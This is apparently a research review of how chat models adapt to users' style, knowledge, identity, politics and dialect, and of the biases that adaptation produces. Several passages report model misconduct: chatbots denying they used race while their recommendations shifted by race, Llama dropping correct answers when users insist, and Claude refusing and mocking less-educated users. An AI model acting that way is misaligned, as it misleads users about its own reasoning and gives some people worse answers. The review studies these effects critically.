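Models trained only to predict text generally copied more than versions tuned to follow instructions, though the tuned versions repeated proper nouns more. Larger models were slightly closer to the human level on most features, but the differences weren't significant.

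Some of the apparent copying has other causes. The researchers limited replies to 40 tokens, or about 30 words, which must have helped the models match the short turns in the film scripts and everyday dialogues. This similarity score also has no baseline, so a model that rarely uses quantifiers such as "some" will match most partners by leaving them out. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the untuned models' high scores.

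They doubt that models converge for the reasons people do. They think models learn to continue a text in the style in which it began, because many of the documents they learn from have a single author. In a conversation, someone else wrote half of the text, so continuing in its style looks like accommodation.

### Convergence in real chats

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), by the same lead researcher, applied the baseline measure to real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. ChatGPT scored higher than its users in every language. In English, it scored 0.068 on function words and 0.442 on common nouns, while its users scored 0.035 and 0.141. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to other people, so users seem to have adjusted to the chatbot about as much as they would to a person.

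The difference between ChatGPT and its users may partly come from the formula, which can also be written as

convergence of B to A = [P(both use it) − P(A uses it) × P(B uses it)] / P(A uses it)

The numerator measures how strongly the two speakers' uses of the feature are linked. In the negation example, it is 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.25 gives the model's score of 0.20. If the user's next messages were linked just as strongly to the model's replies, the user would score only 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, because the model uses negations more often. ChatGPT's messages are usually much longer than its users', so they contain more of almost every feature, and the scores don't correct for this.

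*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) compared messages in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, using rates per word, which are less sensitive to length. The control was random messages from other conversations. On average, GPT-4o's similarity to its own user exceeded the control by 0.068, while users' similarity to GPT-4o exceeded it by 0.037. This supports the claim that the model adapts more than its users do, although the random conversations were often about different topics, which may account for some of the extra similarity.

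GPT-4o's extra similarity was 0.171 in its first reply, then dropped and stayed at about 0.068. Users started lower and gradually moved towards the model in their use of "I" and "you". Some of that change may be normal in conversation, since Chen, Guan and Jeong found that people on the telephone also say "I" less as a call goes on.

GPT-4o matched its user's style most closely when it had seen only one message, whereas Bell expected speakers to adjust as a conversation went on. Copying the user explains this better than gradually learning about the user, although first messages may also contain more about the topic than later ones.

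*LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, by Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, reports that models' answers are closer to the question in meaning than human answers are, but less close in style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, which covers 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports convergence in meaning in about 77% and linguistic divergence in about 57%. These results are compatible with studies that find models do adjust their style, because a measure that subtracts the baseline detects changes in style, not overall resemblance. For example, a formal chatbot can say "you" more often after the user does and still write in a very different style from the user.

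### Describing New York to a stranger

Adjusting to what a listener knows is different from copying the listener's words. In 1987, the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark tested this kind of adjustment by having people describe pictures of New York. Speakers used names such as "Citicorp Building" with listeners who knew the city, and longer descriptions such as "the building with the slanted roof" with those who didn't. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) explains such adjustments by a *partner model*, a mental representation of the person one is communicating with.

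Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues gave three models 80 photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco (*Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*). The user claimed either to live and work in the city or to live in an isolated region outside the US and never to have been abroad. All three models wrote more for the outsider and used a higher proportion of proper nouns for the local.

| Model | Words for a local | Words for a stranger | Proper nouns for a local | Proper nouns for a stranger |
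|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 88 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 126 | 165 | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51 | 64 | 4% | 1% |

When the user wanted to draw the scene from the description, the difference in length nearly disappeared for GPT-4o and Gemini. This makes sense if the models were adjusting to what the user needed, because someone drawing a building needs to know what it looks like even if they know its name.

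But only the local's prompt named the city, which gave the models a clue about what was in the photograph. GPT-4o's descriptions for locals contained only one or two more proper nouns on average, so repeating "New York City" from the prompt could account for much of the difference. A fairer comparison would have the stranger say, "This is New York City, but I've never been there." Adding a condition with no information about the user would show whether the models' default description is closer to the one they write for locals or the one they write for strangers.

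People also shorten their descriptions as they discuss the same pictures repeatedly. To test whether models do the same, Ryskin and colleagues sent GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo three images in one conversation, each showing the same five photographs in a different order. When the user's messages got shorter, GPT-4o's second answer was about 40 words shorter than its first, and GPT-4-turbo's was about 68 words shorter. When the user's messages stayed about the same length, GPT-4o's second answer was only about 7 words shorter. With 16 photographs and user messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second answer was longer than its first.

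The researchers suggest that the models may mainly have been matching the length of the prompts. However, the questions also differed between the two versions. In the version with shrinking messages, the third message asked only whether the order was different. In the constant-length version, it asked the model to explain how the order was different, which takes more words. The models could therefore have given shorter answers because the question was simpler, without matching the prompts' length or tracking what the user already knew.

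### Reasoning about a listener or copying form?

Games in which players describe objects without agreed names are a better test, because a player can see whether a description worked. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), one player described 12 baskets for the other to identify, and they repeated this for four rounds with the same baskets. Human pairs improved from 80% correct to over 90% and used fewer words each round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. The model kept adding new words to its descriptions and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order.

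In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models, and mixed pairs describe abstract figures to each other. Human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs reached 99% accuracy, but their descriptions only shrank from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs got about 70% right by the end. Instructions to be brief and use comparisons such as "leaping dancer" made messages in mixed pairs as short as those in human pairs, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate.

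A speaker who keeps track of a listener should reuse descriptions that worked. In most pairings, players reused more of a description after a success, but GPT-5 didn't show this effect significantly when describing figures to a person unless it was instructed to be brief.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models shorten their descriptions without being explicitly told to. Pairs of GPT-5.5 models averaged 710 words per round when told to be informative but concise. They used about 76% fewer, and stayed highly accurate, when told explicitly to shorten their descriptions over the rounds. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as output format, but GPT-5.5 was evidently able to be brief and didn't do so when given only the general principle. *Post-training for Efficient Communication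 via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that further training on human examples helps models form shorter shared expressions, though still not as well as people do.

Models can adjust when told what the listener knows, but they are much worse at inferring what the listener needs from the conversation so far. This doesn't prove that people reason about other minds while models merely copy. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this reasoning people need to adapt to a listener, and people, unlike models, have a motive to be brief because long descriptions take effort.

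### When the system prompt is wrong about the user

Companies can describe the expected user in the system prompt, but the actual user may not fit that description. One informal test used system prompts that described the user as, for example, a child or a novice cook, while another model played a user whose messages suggested otherwise.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, instructed to be a friendly helper for young children, received messages about investments and maternity leave. In its written reasoning, it identified these as adult concerns but decided to keep explaining them in a child's terms. It adapted more readily when the mismatch was in expertise, perhaps because those users' questions called for a different level of detail. Llama 3.3 70B treated one user as a novice cook throughout a long conversation.

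The test was small, with 16 scenarios run once each and only seven completed with DeepSeek. The model playing the user also sometimes asked for a change outright, which undermined the test. Still, DeepSeek's responses are a useful example of a model apparently inferring one user and writing for another. The company may want this, since a children's service has good reason to keep its language simple whoever seems to be typing.

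### How a chatbot's style affects people

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people in the United States to find an embassy on a map, using either written instructions or directions from a friendly or direct version of a GPT-4.1 chatbot. People who used the friendly version rated their conversations higher than those who used the direct one (about 102 against 96 on a scale from 19 to 133) and found the embassy more often (76% against 62%). The group with written instructions did best.

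The friendly version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned landmarks, so tone may not explain the difference in success. Neither version adapted its tone to the individual, so the experiment shows only that a fixed style can matter and doesn't test whether matching the user's style helps. People wrote messages of about the same length to both versions and didn't generally shift towards the chatbot's style, though their use of some types of word, such as numbers and pronouns, correlated with the chatbot's.

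Satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether the chatbot had helped. People who found the embassy weren't significantly more satisfied than those who didn't, and frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less successful. If the people who rate answers during training respond the same way, a model trained on their ratings could learn to be pleasant without learning to give directions that people can follow.

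### Matching the spelling but not the reader

Suppose someone asks, "What colour is a football?" and a model replies, "The usual colour is brown." The model has copied the British spelling but answered for an American. A convergence study would count the matching spelling but miss the American answer, because such studies compare words and don't check whether the facts suit the reader.

To distinguish copying a user's spelling from adapting to the user's likely country, a researcher could ask the same questions in British and American spelling and score each answer for its spelling and for the country its facts apply to. If British spelling in the question raised the share of answers with British spelling from 2% to 90%, but the share with British facts only from 3% to 10%, the model would mostly be copying.

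Copying a user's style could also make a wrong default harder to notice. Blevins and colleagues warn that human-like convergence may lead people to trust a model even when it is unreliable. A tenant in Leeds who gets an answer in British spelling has less reason to suspect that the rules it gives on deposits are from Ohio.

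## Does the assumed identity change how good the answer is?

A science question, an arithmetic problem or a programming exercise has the same right answer whoever asks it. If a model gets more of them wrong for some users because of who it assumes they are, it harms those users without benefiting anyone. Researchers have found large drops in accuracy mainly when they explicitly described the user to the model or edited the model's guess about the user. When models had only a name or an earlier conversation to go on, the differences between groups were small, and usually much smaller than the differences between individual conversations.

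### Users who describe themselves

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) compares answers to 1,817 multiple-choice questions with and without a short first-person biography before each question. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country. Of the questions, 1,000 came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions answered correctly in one comparison with closely matched biographies.

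| Model | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's hardly changed for anyone. Llama did worse with all four biographies, but its score fell more for the educated American (21 points) than for the less educated one (14 points). On TruthfulQA, Llama did better for the less educated Iranian (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%).

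The wording of the biography also mattered. With a different biography of a less educated Iranian, Claude scored about 80% on SciQ, ten points higher than with the first. Llama scored 89% to 91% with six other biographies of highly educated users, slightly higher than with no biography. Those six came from real PhD students' web pages, and with them the user's country made little difference to GPT-4 or Llama. Claude's SciQ score was 3 to 4 points lower for the Iranians, but its TruthfulQA score was slightly higher for the Chinese users than with no biography. Only one or two biographies represented each type of user, so the scores may reflect the wording of those biographies as much as the type of user.

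Claude also refused more often, declining 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Refusals counted as failures to answer correctly, so they explain part of the fall in accuracy. In some cases Claude said it couldn't give a confident answer "based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to educated users.

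Some of the mocking replies were in broken English, and one included a stage direction about speaking that way. Claude seems more likely to have been playing the person in the biography than talking down to them. The prompt was a biography followed by a question, with no indication of whether the biography described the user or a role to play. A model that took it as a role might choose wrong answers to stay in character, so some of the loss may come from the role Claude adopted and not from the audience it assumed. Introducing the biography with "Here is some information about me, the person asking" would help separate the two effects.

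The paper appeared in 2026, but the models date from early 2024 and are several generations old. The results are a poor guide to current models, since they varied widely even among three models of the same period. The set-up does resemble real use in that chatbots with a memory feature also put stored facts about the user into the prompt.

### Changing only the name

A first name is a much weaker cue than a biography. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and regenerated the replies with different names in the chatbot's memory. A language model then compared the replies. The comparison showed no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality between male and female names, or between names associated with four racial and ethnic groups.

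The researchers also counted pairs of replies that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because replies vary at random, they subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% of pairs overall. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Human raters agreed closely with the model's judgements about gender but less closely about race.

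In one case, a user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the mix of educational and engineering projects varied with the name. The difference disappeared when the user asked for "some" projects instead of "5". A name can evidently affect how the model interprets an ambiguous question, but so can a trivial change of wording.

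Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the training that rewards preferred answers. The biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. Before this training, GPT-4o mini explained "44:4" to Melissa as a ratio of adults to infants and to Anthony as something to do with chromosomes in genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

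This study is now mainly of historical interest, but OpenAI still used a version of the test for GPT-5.6 in 2026. That version has over 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias, and OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use. Prompts chosen for an older model's failures may not be the best ones for finding a newer model's, and the factor of ten may not be right for both models.

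A test that changes only the name also misses the other differences between users. People differ in what they write about and how they write it, but replaying a message under another name keeps both the same. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that not all users tell ChatGPT their name, and that other information probably affects fairness too.

### What real conversations change

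Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested those differences with the 8,011 conversations in PRISM, which includes survey data about its users. They put each conversation before questions about starting salaries, medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and politically charged facts. A salary question, for example, gave the job, location, education and experience, so the right answer shouldn't depend on anything else about the user. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to reply with "yes", "no" or a number.

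The researchers counted a question as sensitive if the model's responses differed significantly between two groups. By this measure, Llama treated Black and White users differently on just under half of the medical questions, and the share exceeded 50% for some other comparisons. They also measured whether the differences went in a consistent direction. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor. But the largest salary gap was only slightly more than $400.

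In June 2026, Neplenbroek and colleagues reran much of this test in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, using three other open-weight models and a second collection of conversations, and focused on the size of the gaps. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most about 2.5 questions out of 50. Between individual conversations, recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 and the other answers by up to 50 percentage points.

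The two studies therefore agree fairly well about the size of the salary gaps. The first study's high sensitivity scores have other explanations. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes", which can move from 52% to 54% without changing the answer. For medicine and law, they also chose the questions each model was most uncertain about, where a small influence is most likely to have a detectable effect.

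Large samples can make small gaps significant too. Among users of Gemma 3 12B, one of the three models, recommendations to two people who had discussed different topics differed by about $1,680 on average. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation s of about $1,500. For two groups of n users each, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

SE = s × √(2 / n)

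With 500 users in each group, the standard error of the gap is about $95, so a gap above roughly $186 would be significant at the usual 5% level. A gap of $360 would be nearly four standard errors, which is strong evidence that it isn't due to chance. But if you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the favoured group would get the higher recommendation only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

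### Topic matters more than group

The topics people had discussed predicted the advice better than their demographics did. In the second collection, where most opening messages came from a fixed list, a regression using topics and many other features explained 78% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's salary recommendations. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while those about budgets or job searches lowered it. Some other effects are harder to explain. For instance, people who had discussed pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

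Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table gives the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations to the two people in each pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who had discussed the same topic got recommendations about $1,500 apart. Changing the topic added about $180 to that gap, and changing the group added between $3 and $14. PRISM's 22 topic clusters are broad and evidently leave out most of what changed the recommendations.

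Conversation topics can produce gaps between groups even if the model doesn't guess who the user is. Younger people discussed job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations regardless of who was asking. Topics explain only part of the gaps, since including them in the regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 14%. Still, the models seem to have inferred little about users' identities. Kimi K2.6 guessed users' traits poorly, and linear probes on the two smallest models recovered them only weakly, with the best scores around 0.4 out of 1 when choosing among all the groups in a category.

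The small gaps between groups suggest little discrimination, though even a small average gap could matter in total if millions of people relied on the advice. They don't show that the advice is good. A salary figure that is wrong by thousands of dollars because of an earlier chat about hotels harms someone preparing for a job interview, whatever group they belong to. Telling the models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user worked only for the political questions.

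The experiments may overstate or understate the gaps that occur in practice. The salary questions were unrelated to the conversations before them, and every user asked them in identical words. Real users would phrase the questions differently, which could widen the gaps, but they might also start a new chat for a new subject, which would remove the earlier topic.

### Code for junior and senior developers

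Programming allows a cleaner comparison because hidden tests can check whether a program works. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B on 1,055 programming problems. Each prompt either gave no information about the user or described them as one of 18 developers, who varied in nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and experience.

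Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems when given no description and about 1.5 percentage points fewer on average when given one. All 18 descriptions lowered the score, but only the 3.6-point drop for a junior, non-binary Indian developer was statistically significant. The significance test counts only the problems Gemini solved in one condition but not the other, which were 78 without that description and 40 with it. If the description had no effect, these problems should split about evenly.

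The drop in all 18 scores is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because each score was compared with the same single set of answers produced without a description. If Gemini happened to do well on that set, every description would look harmful. Comparing the described developers with one another avoids this problem. Gemini's programs were correct only about one percentage point less often for junior developers than for senior developers.

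GPT-OSS seemed to show the opposite, solving 36.7% of the problems without a description of the user and 41.2% on average with one. But it often ran out of space before finishing. It left 275 problems unfinished without a description and an average of 203 with one, and these counted as failures. Among finished answers, the published counts imply success rates of about 50% and 51%. So most of the apparent benefit probably comes from having fewer unfinished answers, and the result is poor evidence that describing the user improves the code.

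The descriptions had a clearer effect on how Gemini wrote its programs. A maintainability index combines a program's length and complexity into a score meant to show how easy it is to change later. Gemini's programs averaged 75.6 without a description and 65.8 when the description was of a junior Spanish woman. The paper's abstract calls the effects on maintainability negligible, but its detailed results class them as medium or large for all nine junior developers. GPT-OSS showed no significant effect.

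A lower index doesn't necessarily mean a less useful program. Gupta and colleagues point out that comments in the developer's own language could lower the index by adding lines. They also tried five ways of describing the user and chose the one that made Gemini mention the user's background most, so ordinary prompts would probably have smaller effects.

### Giving way to an educated user

A model can also make its answer worse by accepting a bad correction. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a 2026 post, tested this on 1,000 school mathematics problems. In each conversation, Llama-2-13B-Chat had already given the right answer, and the user insisted on a wrong one without giving a reason. Steering along a direction for the user's education, as in earlier work by Chen, Wu and colleagues, changed how often Llama accepted the wrong answer. A follow-up swapped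 the answers, so Llama was wrong and the user was right.

| Steering | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Towards an educated user | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 points |
| Towards an uneducated user | 39% | 64% | 25 points |

An equally strong push in a random direction had almost no effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the results. They fit the suggestion that how much a model agrees with a user depends on how reliable a source it assumes the user is.

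Whether it is sensible to defer to someone who probably knows better, as readers of the post argued, depends on how often such people are right when they object. If Llama otherwise keeps its own answer, treating the user as educated leads to more correct final answers than treating the user as uneducated only when more than about 62% of the user's corrections are right. For arithmetic, though, it would be better for the model to redo the sum. Its replies were shortest when it treated the user as educated, which suggests that it wasn't checking.

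Either assumption puts the user at a disadvantage. A user taken as educated almost never hears that a correction is wrong, while a user taken as uneducated has more trouble getting a real mistake fixed. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results, by contrast, less educated users mostly did worse. But the Llama 2 result comes from a 2023 model, and the steering direction may represent something other than education, such as a confident manner. Repeating the test on a current model with real users' corrections would be more informative.

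### When the model recognizes the person

Some products give the model the user's identity. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the logged-in user's e-mail address. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in work for Transluce, tested whether knowing the user's identity affects answers that have nothing to do with the user. They compared answers for 70 well-known AI researchers and other figures in the field, 70 ordinary Americans, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented people with the same employers as the AI figures.

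Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and rated its confidence that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers out of 10. When the audience was a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary American, confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on the dilemmas and 1.5 points lower on the exam questions, and grades were 0.11 lower. Invented colleagues of these figures produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer's name probably accounts for part of the effect.

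These average effects are tiny but highly statistically significant, and a few individuals had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users, whose identities hardly affected the answers. Picking the most extreme of 280 people normally exaggerates the effect, but Zhong and colleagues then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower than for ordinary users in 22 of them, and significantly lower in 16.

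It isn't clear that the answers were worse. If Claude normally overestimates how it would behave or what it can solve, a lower figure could be more accurate. The grades are easier to criticize, because the same work should get the same grade whoever asks. But a shift of 0.11 out of 10 would rarely matter to one user. It matters more for testing, since the people who evaluate a model may see slightly different behaviour from the people who use it.

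### Guessing without acting on the guess

Small effects from natural cues could mean that the model didn't guess who the user was, or that it guessed and gave the same answer anyway. An informal test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 was meant to distinguish these two explanations. One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the tester waited until afterwards to ask what income the model thought each user had.

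Gemini put the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, yet it had recommended salaries of about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but cited the same clues. These answers show that the model could have worked out the difference from what it had read, but they don't prove that it had done so when it gave the advice, because asking afterwards can prompt a new guess.

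When the models wrote fiction, they also gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 a year and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. In 40 replies about chest symptoms, users with six different names all got advice to take the symptoms seriously.

Stating an identity had more effect than hinting at it. Users who wrote "I am a woman" got advice adapted to women, but signing the same request with a woman's name instead of a man's didn't change the advice. Slight cues did change book and travel recommendations, where the best answer can legitimately depend on the reader. A cheerful request with an emoji brought more romance novels, and a blunt one brought more science fiction and thrillers.

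The tester suspects that later training has taught models not to use such guesses where that would look like discrimination. That would fit the drop in bias after reinforcement learning in OpenAI's names study. In the same tester's earlier work with three small open-weight models, steering towards a higher socioeconomic status raised salary recommendations by 141% on average. But steering is a much stronger intervention than a mention of Aspen, so the difference in results may be due to the method as much as the models. The informal test was also too small to detect a gap of a few hundred dollars, the size found in the studies of real conversations.

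## When does adapting to the user help, and when does it stereotype?

Good advice about dieting, debt or where to study depends on who is asking, unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a model gives everyone the same advice on such questions, some people get advice that is wrong for them, but if it adapts to the user, it may be relying on a stereotype.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How can I get in shape for a big event?" A typical answer is to eat slightly smaller portions, lose no more than one or two pounds a week and stay above 1,200 calories a day. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but the calorie limit and weekly weight-loss target could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

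### The case for adapting

The example comes from *Safe for Whom?*, in which Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 questions about health and personal finance that contained no information about the user. People with professional experience in those fields then invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, who differed in circumstances such as income, debt, isolation and illness. OpenAI's o3 model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without knowing who had asked and once for each invented user. The table gives the average scores across the three chatbots.

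| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The answers were the same in every column. On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe", so a test that doesn't account for the user would pass advice that is risky for the people it is most likely to harm.

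The evaluator was a model, o3, and no human experts checked its scores. The appendix to *Safe for Whom?* (2025) shows that the instructions with a user profile also told o3 to consider the user's "vulnerabilities" and described the ends of the scale in the opposite order. These differences may have lowered the scores, but they can't explain the gap between users of low and high vulnerability, because o3 scored both under the same instructions.

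To test whether users could supply the missing facts themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose only from about 3 to almost 4. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists shared on average 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. So people seem to know which facts matter, and the models either needed more than five facts or made too little use of the ones they had.

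A model can adapt to a vulnerable user and still help. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) counts a model as safe for a user only if it recognizes that an answer would endanger that user and declines to give it. For the 17-year-old, a refusal would be better than a calorie target, but a reply that left out the numbers and suggested talking to the treatment team would be better still.

### The case against

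Race shows the other side of the problem. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others used a dialect, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or stated the user's race outright ("keep in mind, I am Black"). For each list of recommendations R, the researchers calculated the average share of people from the user's group g:

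mean share = (1 / |R|) × Σ (people of group g in r / all people in r)

where the sum runs over every recommended place r. Stating a race moved this share a long way towards the user's own group. Associated interests moved it less, but consistently, and dialect hardly moved it at all.

The researchers then asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the results for GPT-4o's neighbourhoods.

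| User's group | Share with no sign of race | Share when the model denied using race | Share when it admitted using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 11.9% | 18.5% |
| White | 39.2% | 39.3% | never admitted |

When GPT-4o denied using race, the shifts were only 1 to 3 points, but all seven chatbots had significant shifts for users who weren't White despite denying it. Chatbots nearly always denied using race when the cue was indirect, which is also when users are least likely to suspect that they did.

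Someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants the model to take that into account, so a shift towards the user's group isn't necessarily a stereotype. A better sign of stereotyping is how much the recommendations narrow, because sending every Black user to the same few places ignores how much Black users differ from one another. For users who said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested contained just 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained over half.

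The chatbots also gave different reasons depending on race. They emphasized part-time work to students whose requests had features of Black speech, and lenient admissions to those whose requests had features of Hispanic speech. All the students had similar grades and the same worry about cost. When students stated their race, the chatbots talked more about science and technology to Asian students and more about agriculture to Black students. The agriculture result may partly reflect university names rather than stereotyping, because several historically Black universities have "Agricultural" in their names.

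But ignoring race wouldn't make the recommendations neutral. White users got much the same places whatever they revealed, which suggests that the default already suited them, though the models may have just ignored the word "White". Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that removing signs of identity gets rid of the stereotypes but gives other users worse service unless they do the extra work of explaining themselves. They also warn that because American cities have long confined minorities to certain areas, a chatbot that steers people by race could do harm even when individual users are satisfied.

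### Answers that follow the user's politics

Adapting to a user's opinions raises a different problem, because the user can enjoy the adapted answer and still be worse off for it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They put these opinions in either ChatGPT's custom instructions or its memory, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions in new chats.

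ChatGPT listed mostly the same recent scientific developments whichever opinions the custom instructions contained. Its choice of news stories varied a lot, even for the same opinions on different days, but showed no link to politics. When the researchers asked for three ways to improve the world, however, the answer for the Republican custom instructions included securing borders and supporting church programmes, while the answer for the Democratic ones included universal education and action on climate change. Neither set of opinions had mentioned immigration or the climate, so ChatGPT had apparently assumed other views typical of each party's voters.

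This is weak evidence, because most answers came from a single run. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. It averaged 0.23 between the two Republican versions (memory and custom instructions) and 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic versions that used memory. By that measure, politics made no more difference than chance or the storage method, so the conclusion depends on the researchers' reading of the answers.

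An experiment by Jin and colleagues gives firmer evidence of harm. They had users state a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then ask about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4 answered 88.7% of questions correctly for users with true beliefs, but its accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower for users with false beliefs, who had a greater need for correct information.

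### Dialect is the hardest case

A dialect speaker can hear a reply in standard English as a correction and a reply in dialect as mockery. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English rate replies to messages written in their own variety. GPT-3.5 mostly answered in standard English. When users wrote in standard American English, its replies had 78% as many features distinctive of that variety as their messages did. For African American English, the figure was 3%.

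Speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties rated these replies as 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than speakers of standard American and British English rated theirs. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of messages used, since those in standard English were Reddit posts and many of the others were personal letters.

When GPT-3.5 imitated the user's style, its replies scored 9% higher for stereotyping and 6% lower for understanding the message than its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but speakers rated them 18% higher for stereotyping. A Singaporean rater called one reply's "super exaggerated Singlish" "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian rater was pleased that ChatGPT responded "like people like me". Both models are now obsolete, but speakers probably still disagree about such imitations.

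Even when a model imitates a dialect well, speakers of that dialect may not want the model to use it automatically. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave models a few authentic examples of African American English before asking them to write it. Black American raters found the results as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and didn't find them mocking. Yet in a survey of 104 Black Americans, most wanted either mainstream English or the option to switch, particularly in formal settings. They were more open to a model automatically matching their dialect when completing text messages than when completing emails.

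When a model completes a user's message instead of replying to it, it writes in the user's voice. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Standard wording in a reply is the model's own style, but in a completion it changes how the user sounds to a friend.

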